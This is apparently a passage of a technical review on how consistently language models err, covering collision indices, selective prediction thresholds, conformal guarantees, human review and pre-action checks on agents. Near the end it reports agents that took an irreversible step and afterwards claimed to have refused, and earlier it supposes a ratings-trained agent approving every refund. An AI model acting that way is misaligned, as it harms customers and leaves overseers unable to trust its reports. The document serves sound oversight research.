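Averaging several outputs reduces the variance share. Hägele and colleagues drew 320 samples per GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged the probabilities it gave each option over groups of up to 32 samples. The variance was inversely proportional to group size, and the bias stayed the same. For the first question in the table above, averaging ten samples would cut the variance from 0.66 to 0.066 and the share from 55% to 11%. An operator who wants to know how well resampling exposes errors should therefore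 measure single samples, even if the deployed system combines several.

### The size of the error

A 2026 blog post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the share of a model's error that is variance doesn't measure how much harm the model does. In its example, a model has a variance of 10⁻³ and a bias of 10⁻⁶, so nearly all of its error is variance, but this alone doesn't show that the model won't work against its users' interests. The post also points out that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly "coherent".

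The objection is correct, and it matters for ordinary systems too. Suppose one support agent fails on 10% of cases with a variance share of 90%, and another fails on 1% of cases with a share of 10%. If every case were run twice, 1.0% of cases would fail both times in the first system and 0.9% in the second. An operator who looked only at the shares would expect a much larger difference in repeated failures. The share is therefore useful only alongside the error rate, and neither number measures how much damage each error does.

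In the revised summary of their paper, Hägele and colleagues say they care more about what errors look like than about how often they occur. In a reply to *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, one of them acknowledged that the word "coherence" had confused readers and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The team also argued that a model with little bias would still be preferable, because its unintended behaviour would be less likely to recur in the same form.

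That argument has some force for oversight, since behaviour that changes between runs is easier to notice by sampling. But it is weaker when an agent acts on its first output. If the agent deletes a customer's account, it doesn't help the customer that nine other runs would have kept it.

The critic and the researchers also disagreed about model size. According to the abstract, larger models are more incoherent "in several settings", while the critic reads most of the experiments as showing no change or the reverse. The revised summary calls the relationship inconsistent, which fits the results better. In the Qwen3 family, incoherence fell with size on easy MMLU questions and either stayed level or rose noisily on the hardest.

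One experiment behind the claim about size has little bearing on repeated runs. The researchers trained small networks with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate an optimisation algorithm. They used greedy decoding and measured variance across different starting points, so the variance came entirely from changes in the input. Tan and colleagues found that the share of errors that repeated grew with model size. An operator therefore can't predict from a model's size whether its errors will vary.

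### The same weights with reasoning on and off

Reasoning models usually also differ from other models in size and training data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Qwen3 avoids this problem because users can switch its reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Althoubi tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in both modes, along with two Olmo-3 reasoning models and two Gemma-3 models without reasoning. Each of the eight set-ups answered 1,171 problems eight times at temperature 0.6, for a total of 74,944 samples.

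To measure how alike the wrong answers were, Althoubi used a collision index, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem, picked at random, are identical:

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of wrong samples and $n_a$ is the number that give the particular wrong answer $a$. Suppose six of eight samples are wrong, four of them saying 60 days, one 14 days and one 45 days. Then

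$$C = \frac{4 \times 3 + 0 + 0}{6 \times 5} = 0.4.$$

If all six had said 60 days, the index would be 1, and if all six had been different, it would be 0. Right answers don't enter the calculation. Althoubi averaged the index over problems with at least two wrong samples:

| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
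| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The index was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. If reasoning had no effect on the index and the comparisons were independent, this would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because the two models come from one family and answered the same problems. Taken separately, six of the ten differences were statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

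Reasoning also changed which problems the index covered. On MATH-500, the 8B model gave at least two wrong answers on 117 problems with reasoning off but only 25 with it on, and those 25 were probably harder. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where both modes gave at least two wrong answers. With reasoning on, the index was still higher in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, and the median difference was 0.12, compared with 0.13 before. Only three of the nine differences were individually distinguishable from chance, so most of the evidence comes from all nine being in the same direction.

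Althoubi also reports that reasoning reduced the number of distinct answers to MATH-500, from 522 to 339 for the 8B model. This is weaker evidence, since a model that makes fewer errors will give fewer distinct answers anyway.

The pattern partly holds for the other models. Before running the analysis, Althoubi predicted that every reasoning set-up would score above 0.45 on MATH-500 and every other set-up below it, and all eight matched the prediction. On GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the two groups overlapped.

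### Fewer problems left to go wrong

Reasoning also made the Qwen3 models wrong less often, which offsets much of the harm from more concentrated errors. The spread of wrong answers can decide a vote only when fewer than half of the samples are right, so Althoubi counted the problems where that happened. Averaged over the ten comparisons, these made up 36.9% of problems with reasoning off and 13.6% with it on.

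The reduction was smallest for the 8B model on GPQA (from 47% to 34%) and largest for the 32B model on AMC (from 31% to 5%). The count includes problems where no sample was right. A vote can't solve those, so the count overstates how many problems a vote could solve. Reasoning also used about 4.5 times as many tokens.

Neither effect shows up clearly in overall accuracy. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 points for the four reasoning set-ups and 3.5 points for the others. But the reasoning set-ups had less room to improve, since they were already right about 96% of the time. Voting cut the error rate by about a quarter in both groups.

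On problems where only a minority of samples were right, the vote still gave the right answer 9.8% of the time with reasoning and 14.4% without. Errors that were more concentrated with reasoning would produce this difference, but there were too few of these problems to rule out chance.

Agreement also predicted correctness slightly less well with reasoning on. These are the AUROCs for the two Qwen3 models:

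| Model and problems | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, MATH-500 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 8B, other four benchmarks | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 32B, MATH-500 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 32B, other four benchmarks | 0.89 | 0.83 |

The differences were small, and their direction varied between benchmarks. Agreement remained a fairly good signal in both modes, better than Ding's results on GPQA would suggest. Part of that gap comes from the benchmark, because on GPQA alone the AUROCs in Althoubi's eight set-ups ranged from 0.61 to 0.80.

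### Why the two findings can both be true

Hägele and colleagues compared longer with shorter reasoning, while Althoubi compared reasoning with none. A model's wrong answers could become more alike when it starts to reason and still vary more on runs where its reasoning is unusually long. Consistent with this, Althoubi cites a 2025 finding by Ghosal and colleagues that forcing a model to continue past its natural stopping point made its answers vary more and lowered its accuracy.

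The two measures also differ, and both can rise at once. The variance share counts switches between right and wrong answers as variation, while the collision index ignores right answers. Suppose that, on one question, switching reasoning on changes a model's answers like this:

| | Right | Wrong answers | Variance share | Collision index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 10% | Three at 30% each | 40% | 0.33 |
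| Reasoning on | 60% | One at 40% | 60% | 1.00 |

With reasoning on, variance makes up more of the error because the model often switches between right and wrong answers. When it is wrong, it gives the same wrong answer each time.

An operator who resamples to catch errors needs to know the chance that a second sample repeats a wrong first answer. For one question, this is $(1-p_c) \times C$, where $p_c$ is the chance of a right answer and $C$ is the collision index. In the example, it is 0.9 × 0.33 = 30% with reasoning off and 0.4 × 1 = 40% with it on, so each error is harder to catch with reasoning on. But the first answer is wrong only 40% of the time instead of 90%, so the chance that both samples give the same wrong answer falls from 27% to 16%.

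For a whole system, counting repeated errors is simpler. The operator asks each labelled question twice, takes the cases where the first answer was wrong, and counts how often the second answer was the same. If 40 of 100 wrong answers are repeated, the estimated repeat rate is 40%, with a standard error of about five percentage points. The estimate applies only to the settings tested, so a new model, temperature or reasoning mode requires a new count.

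### Errors that persist within one answer

Long answers raise a further problem, because a false claim becomes part of the text the model continues from. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) had models write long factual answers without a reasoning step and used Claude with web search to check each claim.

Models were more likely to make an unsupported claim after another unsupported claim than after a supported one. The smallest, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, was 1.08 times as likely to do so, and one with 8 billion was 1.71 times as likely. The larger model still made fewer unsupported claims. After a supported claim, its next claim was unsupported 29% of the time, compared with 74% for the smallest model.

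Chakrabarti then compared the semantic entropy of the first unsupported claim in a run with that of the unsupported claims that followed. In four Qwen3 models, the average was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it fell from 0.26 to 0.17. The later claims made up 10,900 of the 13,758 unsupported claims, so semantic entropy was a weaker warning sign for most of the errors.

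This doesn't show that semantic entropy ranks later claims less accurately. If entropy also decreases for true claims later in an answer, the ranking may hardly change, though a fixed escalation threshold would miss more errors. No one checked a sample of the labels by hand, and the test didn't include models above 8 billion parameters. Chakrabarti also divides error into bias and variance, but that variance is measured across the candidates for a single token and depends on a comparison with a stronger model, so it isn't comparable with the variance share.

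Resampling a whole long answer from the original prompt is probably better than resampling only the later part. If the first false claim arose by chance, some of the new answers won't contain it. But samples that all start from text containing the claim may build on it and agree with one another.

### Training and variation

Training can also make a model's answers more uniform, and the effect on errors depends on what the training rewards. A common form of reinforcement learning penalises departures from the original model. In the ideal case, it changes the probability $p(a)$ of each answer to

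$$p'(a) \propto p(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta},$$

where $r(a)$ is the reward for the answer and a smaller $\beta$ allows larger changes. Take the earlier model whose most common answer is 14 days, although the right answer is 30. Suppose the rewarded answer earns 1, the others earn 0, and $\beta$ is such that the reward multiplies an answer's weight by four:

| Training | 14 days | 30 days (right) | 60 days | Collision index |
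|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 35% | 25% | 0.53 |
| Reward for the right answer | 20% | 68% | 12% | 0.53 |
| Reward for the model's most common answer | 73% | 16% | 11% | 0.77 |

Both rewards make the answers more uniform. Rewarding the right answer cuts the error rate from 65% to 32%. Rewarding agreement with the most common answer raises it to 84% and makes the wrong answers more alike. The same reward would lower the error rate if the most common answer were right, much as a vote does. Real training on one question also affects answers to others, so actual results won't match these numbers exactly.

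Althoubi summarises a 2026 study by Saha and colleagues of reinforcement learning with rewards that software can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. Saha and colleagues found that this training reduced the variety of ways a model would continue its reasoning, and that the loss was in meaning rather than style. But they removed all incorrect responses from the material they tested, so their result doesn't show whether the errors that remain after training became more alike.

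Althoubi's experiment can't show this either, because both modes of Qwen3 have the same weights and therefore the same training. A direct test would compare one model's error rate and collision index before and after a stage of training, on problems that both versions sometimes get wrong. Olmo-3 would suit such a test because its developers have released intermediate versions.

Developers can also train a model on the wrong objective. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's average departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what its developers intended. Better training should reduce the variance and the first kind of bias, but the second kind remains. They believe their benchmarks had little of the second kind, but worry that it would dominate where developers specify the objective badly. For example, a support agent trained only to earn high customer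 ratings might learn to approve every refund. All its samples would agree, and better training on the same ratings would only reinforce the behaviour.

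## Setting the point at which a case goes to a human

In selective prediction, a system answers a case only when a risk score, such as the disagreement between samples, is at or below a threshold, and refers every other case to a person. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers itself. Moving the threshold changes both the coverage and the error rate among the answered cases. A risk–coverage curve plots that error rate against coverage, so a team can see what share of cases it must review to reach a given error rate.

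### An example with 1,000 answers

Suppose a team checks 1,000 of the support agent's answers and finds 100 wrong. It also draws ten samples for each question. The samples disagree on 60 of the wrong answers and repeat the same error on the other 40. They also disagree on 200 of the 900 correct answers. Three possible rules give three points on the risk–coverage curve:

| Rule | Wrong answers referred | Correct answers referred | Coverage | Errors left | Error rate |
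|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer nothing | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100 of 1,000 | 10.0% |
| Refer if agreement is below 80% | 48 | 90 | 86.2% | 52 of 862 | 6.0% |
| Refer any disagreement | 60 | 200 | 74.0% | 40 of 740 | 5.4% |

Referring any disagreement to a human nearly doubles the number of reviews, from 138 to 260, but lowers the error rate by only 0.6 percentage points. About one in three of the first 138 reviews finds an error, compared with one in ten of the extra 122.

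The error rate falls so little partly because the stricter rule also removes 110 more correct answers from the total. The number of errors that reach customers falls further, from 52 to 40, if reviewers correct every error they see.

The last 40 errors all repeat, so they have the same score as 700 correct answers and no threshold can separate them. This score therefore can't be used to meet a 5% target. Referring a random part of the remaining 740 answers would catch some errors but leave the error rate among the rest about the same.

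A better score could do much more with fewer reviews. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the smallest share of cases that any method must refer to bring an error rate $\mu$ down to a target $\alpha$:

$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

Reaching this minimum takes a perfect score, one with which only wrong answers are referred. In the example, the minimum is 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%, so a human would receive 53 wrong answers, and 47 errors would remain among the other 947 answers. The formula is also a quick check on whether a target is realistic. On one set of search questions, the models that Kotte tested were wrong 80% of the time on average, so a target error rate of 10% would mean referring at least 78% of the questions.

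### From a target to a threshold

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the highest error rate that is tolerable among answers nobody reviews.
2. Collect cases from real traffic, run them with the deployed settings, and record each case's score and whether the answer was right.
3. Find the threshold that answers the most cases while keeping the error rate within the target.
4. Test that threshold on labelled cases that played no part in choosing it.
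5. Repeat the test after any change to the model, prompt, temperature or number of samples, and when the mix of cases changes.

Labelling is often the most expensive part. In *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, a trained medical student first graded the models' answers and passed the uncertain ones to two experienced radiologists, which saves specialists' time.

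The agreement rate is a reasonable first choice of score. Kotte compared six scores on eight datasets, and agreement did best on seven of them, with average AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.82. Semantic entropy did badly, but Kotte grouped answers by exact match instead of by meaning, so this wasn't a fair test.

With few samples per case, only a few agreement scores are possible, so many cases tie. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, kept the 30 answers with the highest agreement out of 50, and all 30 were right. But the cutoff fell inside a group of eight tied answers, and breaking the tie differently could have lowered accuracy to as little as 96.7%. A threshold should send either all tied cases to a human or none of them.

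As with stopping rules, a threshold chosen because it looks good on the labelled cases may only have been lucky. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, require an upper confidence limit on the error rate to meet the target. Their simpler version is

$$\hat R + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\hat R$ is the observed error rate among $n$ answered cases and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the true rate is higher than the limit. For 52 errors in 862 answers and $\delta = 5\%$, the limit is 10.2%. Their other version, the Clopper–Pearson limit, uses the exact binomial probabilities and gives about 7.5%. The team in the example could therefore promise an error rate below 7.5%, but not 6%.

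Checking that a strict error target is met takes many labelled cases. Even if a team finds no errors, it needs 59 answered cases to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. This is the same calculation used earlier for rare leaks.

The more thresholds a team tests, the more likely one is to pass by chance. A team testing $K$ thresholds can limit this risk by testing each at $\delta/K$, or by starting with the strictest and stopping at the first one that fails, as Kotte does. Dong and Shinnou's proof covers the first approach, but their experiments tested every observed score as a threshold at the full $\delta$ and continued past failures. The proof doesn't cover that procedure, though the average error rates still stayed below the target in nearly every test.

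### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods use labelled cases to turn any score into a rule with a statistical guarantee. The classical version returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The versions discussed here either return one answer or refer the case to a human. They guarantee that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error rate among answered cases is at most $\alpha$. If no threshold passes the test for this guarantee, the method returns no threshold.

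The guarantee holds even if the score is poor, but a poor score leads to more referrals. Dong and Shinnou tested seven models on TriviaQA, using semantic entropy from ten samples. They randomly split the questions into calibration and test sets 100 times. The table shows results for five of the models with the Clopper–Pearson limit.

| Model | Error rate without referrals | Coverage at 5% target | Splits with no valid threshold at 5% | Coverage at 10% target |
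|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 30% | 99 | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 24% | 34 | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 39% | 4 | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 72% | 0 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 62% | 0 | 99.9% |

With the simpler limit, six of the seven models had no valid threshold for the 5% target in any split.

The guarantee is an average over all answered cases, so it can hide a high error rate in a small group. Suppose the agent answers 900 questions about returns, with 2% wrong, and 100 about warranties, with 30% wrong. The overall error rate is 4.8%, which meets a 5% target. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) found that, with a single overall threshold, individual groups exceeded the error limit in 47% of trials after a moderate change in the mix of cases. Setting a threshold for each group avoids this,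 but each group then needs its own labelled cases.

The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, meaning that labelled and future cases are like random draws from the same pool. A new product line, a new model or a seasonal rush can break this assumption. When Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, the error rate exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 transfers. The models' error rates on the new data were 40% or more before any referrals, so meeting the target would have required referring at least a third of the cases. A method that keeps adjusting the threshold also missed the target in 14 of the 16 transfers.

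One monitor received the right answer to every case, whether it had answered the case or referred it. It referred cases whenever it couldn't certify the error rate, and its error rate never exceeded the target. A support team normally learns the right answer only for referred cases, because nobody checks the others. It can fill part of the gap by auditing a random sample of unreviewed answers. If 6% of unreviewed answers are wrong, a sample of 200 gives an estimate of that rate with a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. The audit can also find repeated errors, which otherwise take a second model or an outside source to detect.

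### Wrong answers with zero entropy

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested whether thresholds on semantic entropy produce the error rates they are meant to achieve. They ran four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and MedicalQA (open-ended medical questions).

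For Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, a large group of answers had zero entropy, including many wrong ones. A threshold must either accept the whole group or refer it to a human, as with the 740 unanimous answers in the example. For Ministral-8B on BioASQ, thresholds set for strict error targets produced error rates well above those targets.

Some of that excess probably comes from how the researchers set the thresholds. They used only 150 calibration questions and chose the largest threshold whose observed error rate met the target, without applying a confidence limit. If 30 of those questions pass a strict threshold and one answer is wrong, the observed error rate is 3.3%, but the true rate could be as high as 15%. Using a confidence limit would have ruled out many of these thresholds, though it couldn't have separated the wrong zero-entropy answers from the right ones.

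To do that, Phillips and colleagues added a correctness probe, which predicts from the model's internal state just before it answers whether the answer will be right. They trained it on 700 labelled questions for each model and dataset, and combined its output with semantic entropy in one score. The AUROCs before and after adding the probe were:

| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
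| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.74 → 0.70 | 0.69 → 0.67 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.84 → 0.91 | 0.72 → 0.72 | 0.65 → 0.68 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.75 → 0.79 | 0.78 → 0.76 | 0.70 → 0.79 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.82 → 0.80 | 0.81 → 0.79 | 0.77 → 0.63 |

The paper's detailed results for semantic entropy don't support its claim that AUROC improved consistently. The AUROC rose in five of the 12 combinations, and the average rose only on TriviaQA. The gap between the target and the real error rate, which matters more for setting a threshold, also shrank in only five. Most of the changes in AUROC are small for a test of 150 questions. The probe clearly helped Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, where many wrong answers had zero entropy.

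The probe looks more useful as a lower-compute substitute for sampling. It reached an average AUROC of 0.81 on TriviaQA when combined with the token probabilities of a single answer, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy from ten samples.

The error rates in this study also cast doubt on the earlier table. Phillips and colleagues found that their models were wrong on 29% to 48% of TriviaQA questions, while Dong and Shinnou report 9% to 17% for models of broadly similar size. Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as correct if its sentence similarity to the reference reached 0.6, so they probably accepted many wrong answers, and a guarantee based on those labels would not cover these errors.

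### What a review can change

Referring a wrong answer to a human doesn't correct it. Sethi separates three claims about confidence scores that people often make together: the score ranks right answers above wrong ones, withholding low-scoring answers makes the rest more accurate, and acting on the score corrects errors. In a text-based household game, agreement across reworded prompts predicted a small model's success with an AUROC of 0.990. But a controller that used this agreement to replace doubtful actions succeeded on the same tasks as greedy decoding. In a longer run, it again changed no outcomes and made 4.32 times as many model calls.

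Sethi's formula for the benefit also applies to human review. If a share $e$ of referred answers are wrong, reviewers fix a share $r$ of those, and they spoil a share $h$ of the correct ones, then the average gain per review is

$$e\,r - (1-e)\,h.$$

Suppose reviewers fix 80% of the wrong answers they see and spoil 5% of the correct ones. In the example with 1,000 answers, the first 138 reviews produce a net gain of one correct answer for every four reviews. The extra 122 reviews under the stricter rule produce one for every 30 or so. They reduce total errors from about 66 to 62, compared with 52 to 40 if reviewers were perfect. The stricter rule is worthwhile only if preventing one error is worth about 30 reviews.

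The number of initial errors limits both what any such system can fix and what a trial can show. In a second test, Sethi used 60 school mathematics problems, of which the model got only four wrong, so a controller could correct at most four answers. A standard paired test needs at least six changes, all in the same direction, for a significant result. Four changes in the same direction would happen by chance 12.5% of the time, so the trial couldn't have shown that even a perfect controller worked. None of the three controllers that checked answers replaced any of the 60.

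A team planning a trial of its referral rule can make the same check in advance. If the agent is wrong 1% of the time and 40% of its errors repeat, a trial of 1,000 cases would include only about six errors that disagreement could reveal.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured the benefit with real reviewers in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). An AI system judged whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies were factually accurate, rating each one up to 50 times. The researchers sent the reviewers the 280 sentences on which agreement among its ratings was 0.62 or less.

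| Who judged | Accuracy on the 280 referred | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| People alone, majority vote | 71.3% | 80.6% |
| AI, with people judging the 280 | 71.3% | 89.3% |

Referral helped because people were more accurate than the AI when its samples disagreed. They were less accurate overall, so sending them everything would have lowered accuracy, and thresholds above about 0.74 gave no improvement over the AI alone. Referral produced about 30 more correct judgements and took about 1,500 human ratings, an average of 5.5 per sentence reviewed. The researchers chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the measured gain may be slightly too high. The reviewers were online workers without particular skill in checking facts, and specialists might do better.

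### Sampling cost, delay and reviewer capacity

Drawing ten samples produces about ten times as many output tokens as drawing one. If the samples run in parallel, the customer waits only for the slowest. But *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that models that reason or act as agents often use two to four times as many tokens and can take 5 to 10 seconds to reply, which it considers unsuitable for high-volume tasks. If each of the ten samples used three times as many tokens as a plain answer, together they would produce about thirty times as much text as one plain answer.

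Sampling repeatedly only when the first answer looks uncertain can save money. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, trained a classifier on the token probabilities of one answer and used it to decide which GPQA questions needed a vote over 15 samples. For Gemma4-31B, they could skip the vote on the most confident 30% of questions without skipping any of the 20 on which the vote was wrong. For Qwen3.5-9B, they could skip 20%. Skipping 30% reduces the average number of samples per question from 15 to 10.8.

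Because the test included only 20 failures, a method that caught all of them could still miss up to 14% of failures on new questions. The single-answer score also can't replace sampling. It scored about 0.42 at finding wrong answers, compared with about 0.78 for agreement among the 15 samples and roughly 0.1 for guessing. Combining the two measures helped slightly in all three models tested, but the differences could be due to chance.

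Reviewers' time is often harder to increase than computing power. If 1,000 cases arrive each day and a review takes five minutes, the 80% rule needs 11.5 hours of work a day and the stricter one 21.7 hours. A team with only ten hours can review 120 cases. It could refer the 120 riskiest and measure the resulting error rate, but that rate may not meet the original target. Loosening the threshold on busy days may also push the error rate above the target without anyone noticing.

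Some reviews also lead to further reviews. *A locally deployed large language model for pathology-informed and nurse-reviewed communication support* reports that two nurses checked 188 texts a model had drafted for patients and for symptom triage in bladder cancer care. Only seven texts needed no edits, and 78 (41.5%) went on to a clinician or pathologist. The nurses initially disagreed on how much revision a quarter of the texts needed. The model was small and dated from 2024, so a current model's drafts would probably need fewer edits, but a staffing plan should still allow for cases that the first reviewer can't settle.

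### How reviewers respond to the system

The information reviewers see affects how well they judge. In the DeepMind study, showing them the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence made them rely too much on the AI. Showing only search results and quoted evidence raised the combined accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. This benefit disappeared as reviewers gained practice, and the kinds of help that steered them more became harmful. Jain and colleagues therefore argue that teams need to keep adapting the assistance.

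*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar problem on 122 low-confidence questions. Showing people the model's two most likely answers helped when the model was right, but made no significant difference on the 76 questions where it was wrong. If a support agent refers a case because its sampled answers split between 14 and 60 days, and the right answer is 30, a reviewer who sees both answers may overlook the right one. It's probably safer to show the reviewer the customer's question and the policy document first.

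Telling people that the system has declined to answer can change their decisions. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. For conditions the AI got wrong, the clinicians' treatment decisions were right 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its predictions. When the system withheld those predictions and notified the clinicians that it was deferring to them, accuracy recovered only partly. The clinicians also failed to treat conditions significantly more often than without AI. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, though the study didn't establish why.

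That experiment used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold, so it tested the clinicians' response rather than a real detector. Telling reviewers only that "the system could not answer" may therefore cause errors of its own, so a team should check which kinds of mistakes its reviewers make.

Unflagged errors are a further concern because people may take the absence of a flag as a sign that an answer is safe. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls it an omission error when someone fails to act because the AI didn't prompt them. In the example, the 80% rule leaves 52 wrong answers unflagged.

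Experience only partly protects people from wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When suggestions were wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The system was simulated and wrong unusually often, so the effect in practice could be quite different in size.

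Requiring people to confirm each answer doesn't ensure that they check it. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 people who briefly used an AI tool for literature reviews reported high trust in summaries they hadn't checked, even though the tool had mandatory checkpoints. Trust was self-reported, and the study didn't measure how many errors people missed.

There is little evidence from live clinical use on whether outcomes improve when cases go to a human because a model's sampled answers disagree. *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models* suggests that agreement between samples could guide escalation. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* proposes a workflow for examining disagreement, but warns that nobody has validated the workflow and that its safeguards need testing.

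An operator can test part of this directly by adding some unflagged answers that are known to be wrong to those that staff see before customers do, and counting how many the staff catch. If staff catch only 10%, the operator shouldn't rely on them to find the errors that the threshold lets through.

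## Using repeated runs to check agents

An operator can sample ten answers from a language model and discard nine, because an answer has no effect until someone uses it. But an agent looks up records, sends emails and issues refunds as it runs, so running one refund request ten times on a live system could pay the customer ten times. Repeated runs can still expose an agent's errors, but the operator has to choose which steps to repeat and in which environment.

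### Small differences and different routes

An agent works in a loop. The model proposes an action, software carries it out, and the result becomes part of the prompt for the next action. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) studied how runs diverge in this loop. They collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents to resolve 500 real software issues, with ten attempts per issue in each set-up.

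Runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their text. In one pair at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens in both runs, then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" in one and "Let me check the Django source code" in the other. In the first run, the model searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the issue.

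Setting one agent's temperature to zero moved the point where its runs typically diverged from token 5 to token 56. It didn't make the agent's overall score steadier, and it cut the success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%.

Runs can also differ and still both be correct. For example, a support agent may read the returns policy before or after it looks up the order. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, tested which differences are associated with failure. Six models each did 19 office tasks ten times with simulated tools. When runs mostly called the same tools in the same order, 90.2% were correct, compared with 61.2% when they didn't. Differences in the arguments (the values passed to a tool, such as a search phrase or a date) were not significantly related to success.

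Most of the differences were probably harmless rewordings, but ignoring arguments on this evidence would be a mistake, because the arguments in a refund include the amount and the account number.

### Comparing actions before taking them

A proposed action is text until software executes it, so an operator can sample ten proposals at the same point in a run, compare them, and execute one or none. Suppose seven proposals are to refund \$80, two are to refund \$800, and one is to ask the customer for an order number. Software compares the tool, account and amount in each proposal and calculates 70% agreement. If the operator requires 80%, a person decides what to do before any money moves.

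Drawing several proposals is most worthwhile before actions that are hard to undo. If a run has 30 actions and only two change anything, drawing ten proposals before each of those two and one before each of the others takes 48 proposals, compared with 300 for drawing ten before every action.

The check has to come before the action, because someone who reads only the agent's final message would learn of a mistake too late. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents recognise when not to act, found agents that took an irreversible step and afterwards claimed to have refused. In one of its examples, a traveller asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. The agent should confirm that the seat is available before it cancels the first flight.

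Comparing proposals misses errors from earlier in the run. If the agent has opened the wrong customer's record, all ten proposals may refund the wrong customer. Looking up a record is usually safe to repeat, though, so the operator can run the lookup several times from the original request and check that every run reaches the same record.

High agreement at each step is also weak evidence that the whole run is correct. Suppose an agent gets each of ten steps right in 95% of runs. About 60% of runs contain no error if the errors are independent, but 95% do if the same 5% of runs go wrong at every step. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) made this point formally in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* and found that step errors in real runs are linked.

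Sampling several proposed actions can also make an agent better at its task. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had one model propose four or eight actions at every turn and a second model choose which to execute. They tested this on 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal.

| Model proposing actions | One proposal | Four | Eight | Tokens, relative to one proposal |
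|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon-375B | 73.3% | 77.9% | 76.7% | 3.6 to 6.3 times |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 47.5% | 52.8% | 55.2% | 5.2 to 8.7 times |

Both models also solved more tasks in all four attempts and needed 40% to 50% fewer actions. Two proposals gave about the same results as one.

The model that chose among the proposals was always stronger than the one that made them, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model can usefully choose among its own proposals. One of the choosers, Kimi K3, scores about 88% on this benchmark by itself in public tests with different agent software, so an operator with access to it might do better to use it as the agent.

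A system that always carries out the best of several proposals will still act when every proposal is bad. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) describes a controller that chooses at each turn whether to act, gather more evidence, ask the user or escalate. To train it, the developers tried each option from a saved copy of the environment and recorded whether the task succeeded, what the interaction cost and whether a critical error occurred. Once trained, the controller scores the options and the agent carries out only one.

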